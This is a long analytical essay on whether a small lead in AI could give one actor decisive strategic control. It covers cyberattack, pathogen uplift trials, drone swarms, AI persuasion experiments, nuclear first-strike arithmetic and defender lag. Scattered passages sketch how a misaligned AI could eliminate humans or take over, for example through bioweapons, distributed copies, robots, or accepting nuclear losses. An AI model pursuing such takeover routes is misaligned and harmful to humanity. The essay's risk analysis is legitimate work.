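The chance of a break-in falls from 20 percent to 15 percent when $x$ is 1, but it climbs back to 21 percent when $x$ is 8 and reaches 46 percent when $x$ is 99. Here growth favours the defender first and the attacker later, the reverse of what Garfinkel and Dafoe found. In this example the defender's benefit is limited because the attacker keeps adapting, but the attacker's power has no limit. Neither model is based on data that would show which is right. The models differ in whether the defender can run out of things to fix. A finished program has a limited number of flaws, but there is no such limit on the ways to trick an employee into giving away a password.

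### Whether the balance has ever changed

Some people doubt that technology shifts the balance much. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in December 2023 that the share of the world's population killed in war has shown almost no long-run trend since 1400, although armies went from swords to bombers. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace. One reason he gives is that every attacker is also a defender. An army has to hold the land it conquers and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes defending harder for the people who use it.

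*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply from February 2024, objects that deaths don't measure the balance, because wars can last longer and kill more people when defense is strong, as in the First World War. It suggests measuring territory instead. Four states (Russia, Canada, China and the United States) now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 percent. Territory is also an imperfect measure, because railways and tax offices help states grow too, and because the number of countries has more than doubled since 1945, though few would say defense has become that much easier.

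The reply's other points bear more directly on a decisive advantage. According to the reply, what matters is whether one side ever has enough of an advantage to conquer the other, since a long-run average doesn't help a society that has already been destroyed. An AI that wanted to get rid of humans might also not have to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the air, for example, humans would need sealed buildings to survive, while the AI might need no protection.

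The reply also points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. No known war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide, but several a century have done so since. One commenter had a different explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the country's people, by that commenter's figure, but barely raised the worldwide death rate.

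In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok attributes the stability of this balance to how defenders react. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would pay for any protection that cost less than the carriers were worth. Defenders can therefore justify spending more to stop weapons that threaten greater losses.

This argument is a good reason not to assume that a cheap attack means certain defeat, but it doesn't show that the balance stays the same. If a navy has to spend a billion dollars to stop $10,000 worth of drones, the balance has moved a long way toward attack, even if the navy never loses a ship. The argument also holds only if the defender has time to react and something worth buying. Both are more likely over the decades that Tabarrok's data cover than in the weeks or months after a rival's AI makes a sudden advance.

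Other historians and soldiers think the balance changes often. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a balance that has shifted constantly through history, driven by social, economic and political changes as well as technology. If so, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because technology could change a great deal without a corresponding shift in the balance.

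### One balance or many

Another objection is that the balance between attack and defense is too vague a concept to measure. The political scientist Jack Levy reached roughly that conclusion in 1984. An essay published by The Course Correct uses imaginary countries to argue that there is no single balance to measure. Countryland must spend three times as much to take half of Nationplace, which is mountainous, as Nationplace must spend to stop it. Taking all of Nationplace might cost the same as defending it, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything. If Nationplace attacks instead, it might need to spend only a sixth of what Countryland must spend to protect itself.

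When either country might attack first, the essay multiplies the two ratios, following the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. Three times one sixth is one half, and the essay takes a product below 1 to mean that both countries would rather attack than defend. But the product shows only that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of them. If attack costs Countryland 3 and defense 12, while attack costs Nationplace 2 and defense 1, the ratios are still 3 and one sixth, but Nationplace would rather defend.

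In the essay's last example, a country makes itself less safe by improving its defenses. Countryland builds impenetrable walls against both its neighbours. A third country, Stateground, has long stocked contagious biological weapons that it didn't dare use, because the disease would have spread back across the border. Now the walls would stop it from spreading back. The essay concludes that people who want to protect the world by speeding up defensive technology need to ask which conflicts each technology affects, and that good relations between countries may matter more.

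Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid vagueness by defining the balance only for a given objective, form of conflict and pair of opponents, and by treating success as a matter of degree. The balance is still hard to measure, because someone has to work out $F$ for each case. Garfinkel and Dafoe admit that forecasts of the balance have often failed, and that people sometimes miss a change that has already happened. Before the First World War, most analysts didn't see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense, and several governments went to war expecting to win quickly. A government with a lead in AI could make the same mistake, because it can study its own systems closely but can only guess how well its rival's defenses would work against them.

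## Whether one domain that favors attack could be enough

A slight lead in AI could be decisive even if only one kind of conflict favors attackers and almost all the others favor defenders. According to the gap view, a slight lead isn't enough because opponents with nearly equal AI can use it to defend themselves. But this defense fails in any domain where AI helps attackers a great deal and defenders hardly at all.

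### The argument

1. In some domain, attacking takes far less effort than defending, even when both sides have good AI.
2. A small general lead in AI makes its holder the first to master the attack, and for a while nobody else can carry it out.
3. The holder can turn the attack into lasting control over everyone else.
4. So a small general lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

A single domain has to satisfy all three premises, and the first two are hard to satisfy together. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. In that case the leader's better model can't protect it, and a rival who reaches the same level six months later can threaten the leader with the same agent. The more a domain favours attack, the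 less a lead helps once a rival can attack too. The leader's monopoly lasts only as long as its time lead, so it has to use that time to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

Adherents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expect the leader to forcibly stop all other AI programs, either by threatening their owners or by attacking them. Whether a threat is enough depends on the weapon. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, separates public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew. The owner of a covert weapon can't threaten others with it without revealing it, so the weapon is useful only if the owner attacks.

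### Cyberattack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argues that attackers have a large advantage against power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The main reason it gives is that software flaws in these systems are slow to fix. Repairs can take years or decades if the company that wrote the software has closed or other equipment needs the old version. Software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser, is much more resilient.

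An AI system might write a software fix in minutes, but a water company could still take a year to install it, and some large electrical components take years to replace. Defenders of infrastructure therefore need new equipment, spare parts and staff who can run a plant by hand, as well as better AI.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single balance can be defined for cyberspace, as do critics of the whole concept, though many people believe that attackers have the advantage throughout it. Whatever the balance, cyberattacks have so far done damage without giving anyone control. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. AI might allow much larger attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but they think even this would give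 only "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the owner's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage against a nuclear power.

A cyberattack comes closest to satisfying the third premise when it targets a rival's data centers, because a long enough shutdown would turn a small lead into a large one. But the rival would probably find and fix the flaw it exploited after the first attack, and the leader would need a new flaw each time the rival recovered.

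### Engineered pathogens

Biology probably satisfies the first premise better than any other domain. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that cures take a long time to develop, that many viruses still have none, and that a pathogen multiplies while defenders work. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but Western countries began vaccinating the public only in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the eleven months in between, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little time.

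Defenders would gain more from factories on standby, stocks of protective equipment and early detection, all of which have to exist before an attack. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends restricting access to models, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse and preparing a response, among other layers of protection, because no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

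It is less clear how much AI helps the attacker. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

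The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

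The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

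Later work makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

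GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody knows yet whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory, and calls for new study designs that test experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

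This matters more for terrorism than for a decisive advantage, because a government or a leading AI company can hire virologists instead of training novices. The trial bears on how many people could do great harm, which is a good reason to worry about AI and biology, but it doesn't test whether a small lead would let anyone rule.

### Drone swarms

Drones are a better tool for control than pathogens, because their owner can choose targets, patrol captured territory and keep factories and cities intact. Defenders would need sensors, jammers and interceptors nearly as cheap as the drones, placed around everything worth protecting. They could send better software to existing interceptors in a day, but building millions more would take months or years.

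A small lead in AI probably wouldn't give a monopoly on drones. The leader's software would steer its drones better, but its rivals would have drones too. By Lanchester's square law, making each drone twice as effective makes up for being outnumbered by only about 1.4 to 1, so a leader with fewer factories could lose to a follower with slightly worse software.

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of what happens when both sides have drones. The Russian and Ukrainian governments each say their country built more than a million in 2024. Russia gained less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory that year. People steered most of those drones, so the war is weak evidence about swarms that coordinate themselves.

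Secrecy could make a small swarm more valuable. Pimpale's example of a covert capability is a swarm that an AI company hides from its own government, and that would lose its value if the government found out. Such a swarm might kill a country's leaders in an afternoon. Holding the country afterwards would take a far larger swarm, and a factory big enough to build it would be hard to hide.

### Persuasion

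Persuasion is the most direct route to control, because an attacker who persuades people to obey takes over a country that still functions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is. The experiments, first published in June, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI in coaching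 sessions didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

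Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. But people may talk to the same AI every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

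These results compare AI with humans, but a leader with a small lead would face rivals who also have AI. The models in the experiments came from four different companies. If their advantage comes mostly from how many claims they can make, a slightly older model would probably persuade nearly as well, and the second premise would then fail.

If platforms cooperate, defenders could respond within weeks by using their own AI to argue the other side and having platforms check whether accounts belong to people. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. But Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that if all sides rely on the same few models, the companies that supply them could tilt every contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. That power would depend more on a company's market share than on the size of its lead.

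### Destroying and prevailing

A weapon can be impossible to stop and still bring its user no power. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Police raided its buildings two days later and arrested its leader within two months. A far deadlier attack could also fail to give anyone control, because the attacker's enemies could recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity can never recover its potential.

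Pimpale borrows a similar distinction from nuclear strategists. A countervalue strike destroys what a country values, such as cities and food supplies, while a counterforce strike destroys its means of fighting back. Engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids are mostly countervalue. They can do terrible harm to a country while leaving its missiles, submarines and reasons for revenge intact. The leader can prevail only if it can also prevent retaliation.

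A pathogen also threatens the attacker's own people. A government could vaccinate them in advance, but other countries would notice a campaign of that size, and the pathogen might evolve until the vaccine no longer worked. A small group could vaccinate itself in secret, but after the pandemic it would have too few people to run power stations and factories, let alone hold territory against the survivors.

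An AI that wanted humans out of the way could prevail simply by destroying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an AI that cripples humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, over a period longer than any human life. Until then, its computers would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people currently supply. Until robots can do this work, an AI that killed its operators would probably soon shut down. Even an enormous lead in biology might therefore not be decisive without enough robots.

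Deterrence protects against some of these attackers. It works only if the attacker has something to lose and the victim knows who attacked and can still respond. Most governments have a great deal to lose, but Pimpale notes that terrorists and some dictators may not value their own lives or those of their country's citizens. Threatening an AI's data centers would deter the AI only if it had no copies elsewhere and cared about continuing to exist.

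Victims may also not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to make cyberattacks harder to trace. According to a Homeland Security Newswire summary of work for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, investigators are still not fully ready to identify who carried out a biological attack. A state that thought it could stay anonymous might take risks that it would not take openly, but it would almost certainly lose its anonymity if it went on to rule the world.

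Most of the attackers who are hardest to deter would be unable to rule after an attack. Terrorists have no administration or army to take over with, and states that have both also have cities that others could destroy in retaliation. The exception would be a misaligned AI with copies in many countries and robots to maintain them.

### Guarding many domains at once

Like an army on a long border, defenders have to protect every domain, because they don't know which one an attacker will choose. Suppose that in domain $i$ the defender must spend $c_i$ times as much as the attacker to be safe. Against an attacker who can put a budget $A$ into any one domain, the defender needs

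$$D = A \sum_i c_i$$

Suppose a defender must spend $1 for every $1 an attacker could spend on cyberattack, drones or persuasion, and $5 for every $1 an attacker could spend on pathogens. If the attacker could put its whole budget into any one of these, defending against all four takes eight times that budget. Vaccine factories and better screening would halve the total if they brought the pathogen figure down to $1. So one domain that strongly favors attack can take up most of a defender's budget even if nobody attacks there.

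The formula assumes that defenders can't move their effort once they see the attack coming, but they can move some of it. General-purpose AI makes defenders more flexible, though only in the parts of defense that consist of thinking. A thousand copies of an AI system could switch within minutes from looking for software flaws to analysing a new virus, but a radar station can't be converted to make vaccines.

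Attacks in different domains can reinforce each other when the defense against one depends on something another can disable. Suppose a drone attack succeeds 10 percent of the time against working air defenses and 80 percent of the time when they are down, and a cyberattack takes them down 30 percent of the time. The combined attack succeeds 31 percent of the time. If slightly better AI raises the cyberattack's chance of success to 60 percent, the combined attack succeeds 52 percent of the time, even though the drones are no better. Similarly, a blackout could slow the response to an epidemic, and a persuaded employee could let an attacker into a network. Defenders can limit this by giving each defense its own power supply and communications.

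An attacker who only wants to do damage can pick the weakest defense, but one who wants control must disable the opponent's weapons, stop its AI program, prevent outsiders from helping and keep order afterwards. The defender may need to hold only one of these domains. If each of the four steps has a 95 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all four work is only 81 percent, and the remaining 19 percent chance of failure is not negligible. A small lead in one domain could be enough if success there also brought success in the others, for instance if a single cyberattack disabled weapons, data centers and communications together.

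## The margin needed to escape nuclear retaliation

A leader in AI could win every other kind of contest and still be unable to dominate a state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote about this problem in Foreign Affairs and explained their reasoning in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Between nuclear powers, Winter-Levy says, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war usually prevails, even if it has fewer weapons and less money. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't push Russia far on anything the Russian government considers vital.

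The leader has three ways to escape retaliation. It can destroy the rival's weapons before they launch, stop the order to launch from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### How reliable the attack has to be

Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker destroys each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is $p^{100}$, which is only 37 percent if $p$ is 0.99. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a $p$ of about 0.9995, or one miss in 2,000. If the rival doubles its arsenal, the attacker must halve its miss rate to keep the same chance.

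The standard drops quickly if the attacker will accept some losses. This table shows what it needs for a 95 percent chance of staying within its limit:

| Surviving weapons the attacker would accept | Chance of destroying each weapon that it needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% |
| 2 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 97.4% |
| 20 | about 86% |

Strategists disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think an attack that leaves even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons intact is pointless, because the remaining weapons would devastate the United States. The American government has long planned to limit damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The required margin therefore depends partly on how much a leader is willing to lose, which cannot be determined by measuring AI.

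The calculation also treats every hit and miss as independent, when one cause could decide the fate of many weapons at once. Suppose all 100 weapons rely on the same command links, and the attacker has a probability $c$ of cutting those links so that no surviving weapon can launch. Its chance of escaping retaliation becomes

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,p^{100}$$

With $p$ at 0.99 and $c$ at 0.9, the chance of escaping retaliation is 94 percent instead of 37 percent. Even an attacker that could destroy only nine weapons in ten would escape retaliation about 90 percent of the time.

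A common cause can also hurt the attacker. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has a decoy that fools all the attacker's sensors, the attacker can't have more than a 90 percent chance of success, however good the rest of its plan is. With $p$ at 0.9995, its chance falls from 95 percent to 86 percent. Such a failure would also be far worse than a few unlucky misses, since most of the 100 weapons might survive.

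### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one. AI might help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones.

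Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks satellites and drones could find and follow submarines by the mid-2030s. He proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which in some conditions can detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and drones would follow those the satellites found.

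Specialists in submarine warfare are much more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that algorithms can extract only so much from noisy and deceptive data, and that a country can use the same sensors more easily to guard its own submarines near home than to hunt another country's across an ocean.

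Forecasts in calendar years may be misleading if AI speeds up research. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. At that pace, Stefanick's 20 years would take two. But faster research would also help the side that is hiding, and someone would still have to build the satellites and drones.

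The United States probably also needs a smaller margin than China. American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay mostly in defended waters near home. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, because they were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

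### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze, so AI could help find the trucks without new sensors.

A missile truck's chance of surviving a nuclear strike depends on how far it can drive before the warhead arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut the area to about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would make either area four times as large.

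The defender has other cheap responses. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, decoy launchers, and attacks on satellites during a crisis. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, found that radar satellites are vulnerable to several countermeasures that cost little or already exist, and concluded that such satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously. This matters for the size of the lead because a country can hang nets over its roads without good AI.

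### Missile defense

An attacker that can intercept missiles doesn't have to destroy all of them before they are launched. If it destroys each of 100 weapons with probability 0.99 and intercepts each survivor with probability 0.95, each weapon has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through, and the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of escaping retaliation.

Intercepting missiles from Russia or China is very difficult. A defender has less than 30 minutes to track hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from the decoys. Decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

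Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price didn't change, the defender could afford more interceptors than the rival could afford missiles.

Pimpale's example needs the cost of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, but he predicts only about a tenfold fall, which would bring them down to the cost of missiles. Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. He cites two space companies that spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products, and the rest on research and administration. Eliminating research and administration would make the products two or three times cheaper. Pimpale expects further savings because part of the production cost is also office work, and because component prices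 include their makers' research. But a rival only slightly behind in AI would be making its own missiles cheaper too, so his argument requires a wide gap.

Even perfect missile defense might not prevent nuclear retaliation. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead, and a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

### Command systems and leaders

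Winter-Levy sees the most uncertainty, and the most plausible role for AI, in cyberattacks on command systems. An attacker might disable early warning or block the order to launch, if only for long enough to find the remaining weapons. But the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and nuclear powers use backups that run on different frequencies and software. An intruder would also have to go undetected for a long time, and a government that found the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

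RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might allow a "splendid first cyber strike", meaning one that completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate with its own cyberattack (The Washington Times, 2025). That would be a great advantage, but the victim would still have its missiles.

An attacker could also try to kill the leaders who would order retaliation, which Aschenbrenner expects drones to make easier. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon to destroy. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear attack seems to have destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate automatically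 if the leadership was gone. With such arrangements, cutting the command links could cause a launch, and $c$ in the formula above would be much lower than the chance of doing so.

### Aschenbrenner's claim and the sceptics

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. He expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of the rival's missiles. He thinks a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps months in an intelligence explosion, would be enough to do this without significant casualties on the leader's side.

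Only some of the sceptics' objections depend on the pace of AI progress. Cheap countermeasures take time to deploy, so a sudden advance could arrive before they were in place. Physical limits and the difficulty of testing an attack would remain however fast AI improved. An attacker cannot rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, and cannot accurately simulate a secret command network without knowing how it works. A single captured mouse-sized drone could also expose the plan.

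The leader's uncertainty may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether he would trust it enough to attack. As with the unknown decoy, better AI would help only if it also removed that doubt.

The lead an attacker needs depends on how fast a worried rival adapts. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and increased military power extremely quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. Winter-Levy argues that the rival's response also depends on what it can see. It would notice thousands of interceptors in orbit years before they were ready, but it might never learn that the leader had become much better at analysing existing images. Winter-Levy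 and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusions.

Rivals may also react before there is a real threat. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) describes a RAND report which warned that even a modest improvement in locating missiles could seriously undermine a state's sense of security. A frightened state might build more warheads, drive its launchers faster or let junior officers decide to fire. These steps would make a disarming attack harder and an accidental war more likely.

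AI could even strengthen deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors list a "fog of war machine", AI that produces elaborate deceptions, among the weapons that might upset the nuclear balance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that the same machine would help states hide their forces. Geist's view seems more plausible for a disarming attack, because the attacker has to see through every deception.

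### Going around deterrence

A leader might try to dominate a nuclear power without giving it a reason to fire. Economic growth alone probably wouldn't be enough. If the leader's economy grew by 30 percent a year for ten years while an equally large rival's grew by 3 percent, the leader's would end up about ten times as large. That is a smaller economic lead than the United States now has over Russia. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, by Winter-Levy's figure, and still can't force it to do much.

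These cases involve threats and sanctions, so they are weaker evidence about bribery. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s in return for aid and security assurances. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, so a government today would want a better guarantee. But a very rich leader could offer far more, or pay individual generals and ministers. Persuasion could work similarly if its effects lasted, though most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months.

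Deterrence is weak against gradual moves such as bribes and trade deals, because no single one is worth a nuclear war. The leader could end up with nearly all the world's wealth while a few nuclear powers kept control of their own territory. It would dominate almost everyone, but it would not have Bostrom's "complete world domination" unless those states also gave in.

A misaligned AI might not mind losing cities. If it controlled one country's arsenal and cared only about its own machines, it could accept 20 surviving warheads, while a president would accept none. By the table above, it would then need only about an 86 percent chance of destroying each of the rival's 100 weapons, so it could attack with a much smaller lead than a government would need.

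Even if the prospect of losses didn't deter an AI, retaliation could still destroy the power stations and factories that keep it running, and so stop it from winning. But the victim would have to know where these were, and some of them might be in its own cities.

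## How far behind defenders' AI can be and still protect

Only a few states can deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Everyone else has to block an attack or recover from it, and they will increasingly use AI to do so, though their AI may be worse than the attacker's. The defender lag is how far the AI used for protection trails the AI used for attack, in time or capability. How much lag defenders can tolerate depends on how quickly they can turn their AI's discoveries into working protection.

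### The same gap in both directions

Suppose the best AI is six months ahead of the next best, and defenders need three months to patch their software once their AI can find the flaws in it. If the defenders have the better AI, they finish patching three months before attackers can find the same flaws. If the attacker has the better AI, the defenders find the flaws six months after the attacker does and need three more months to patch them, so they are exposed for nine months.

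Let $T$ be the time needed to deploy defenses. For defenders with a head start of $H$ over the attacker,

$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\ T - H)$$

and for defenders who lag behind the attacker by $L$,

$$\text{exposure} = L + T$$

| Time to deploy defenses | Exposure if defenders are six months ahead | Exposure if the attacker is six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | 6.5 months |
| Three months | None | 9 months |
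| One year | 6 months | 18 months |

Fast patching can remove the exposure completely when defenders are ahead. When the attacker is ahead, even instant patching leaves six months.

People often confuse defending against attackers who trail the AI frontier with defending against the developer who leads it. Most of the evidence is about attackers who trail, as are warnings that criminals will soon have powerful hacking tools. A decisive strategic advantage belongs to whoever is at the frontier, so success in staying ahead of criminals is weak evidence that anyone could resist the leading developer.

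A leading attacker also keeps improving, so it has new methods by the time defenders have dealt with one, and their protection is always nine months out of date. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. At that pace, AI can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months and 3.8 times as long after nine, so the time defenders spend patching widens the gap considerably. Two models released in spring 2026 exceeded the trend.

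### The head start over weaker attackers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the defenders' head start an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She objects to trying to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely, which Hendrycks and his co-authors support, because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. AI that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, so a ban would have to cover more people every year and would become less and less effective.

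She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier. Defenders can do much of the preparation she has in mind without advanced AI, including teaching water and power companies about coming attacks, planning for recovery, and stockpiling protective equipment. She limits the idea to attackers who trail the frontier and doesn't expect it to work nearly as well against AI that escapes human control. Even against ordinary misuse, she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

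The best measurements of the buffer are for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, which a criminal can run without supervision, with the leading closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier than GLM-5.2.

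AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who need three months to patch would now have one to four months to spare. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI thinks it slightly understates the open models' abilities because its testers didn't try to get the most out of them.

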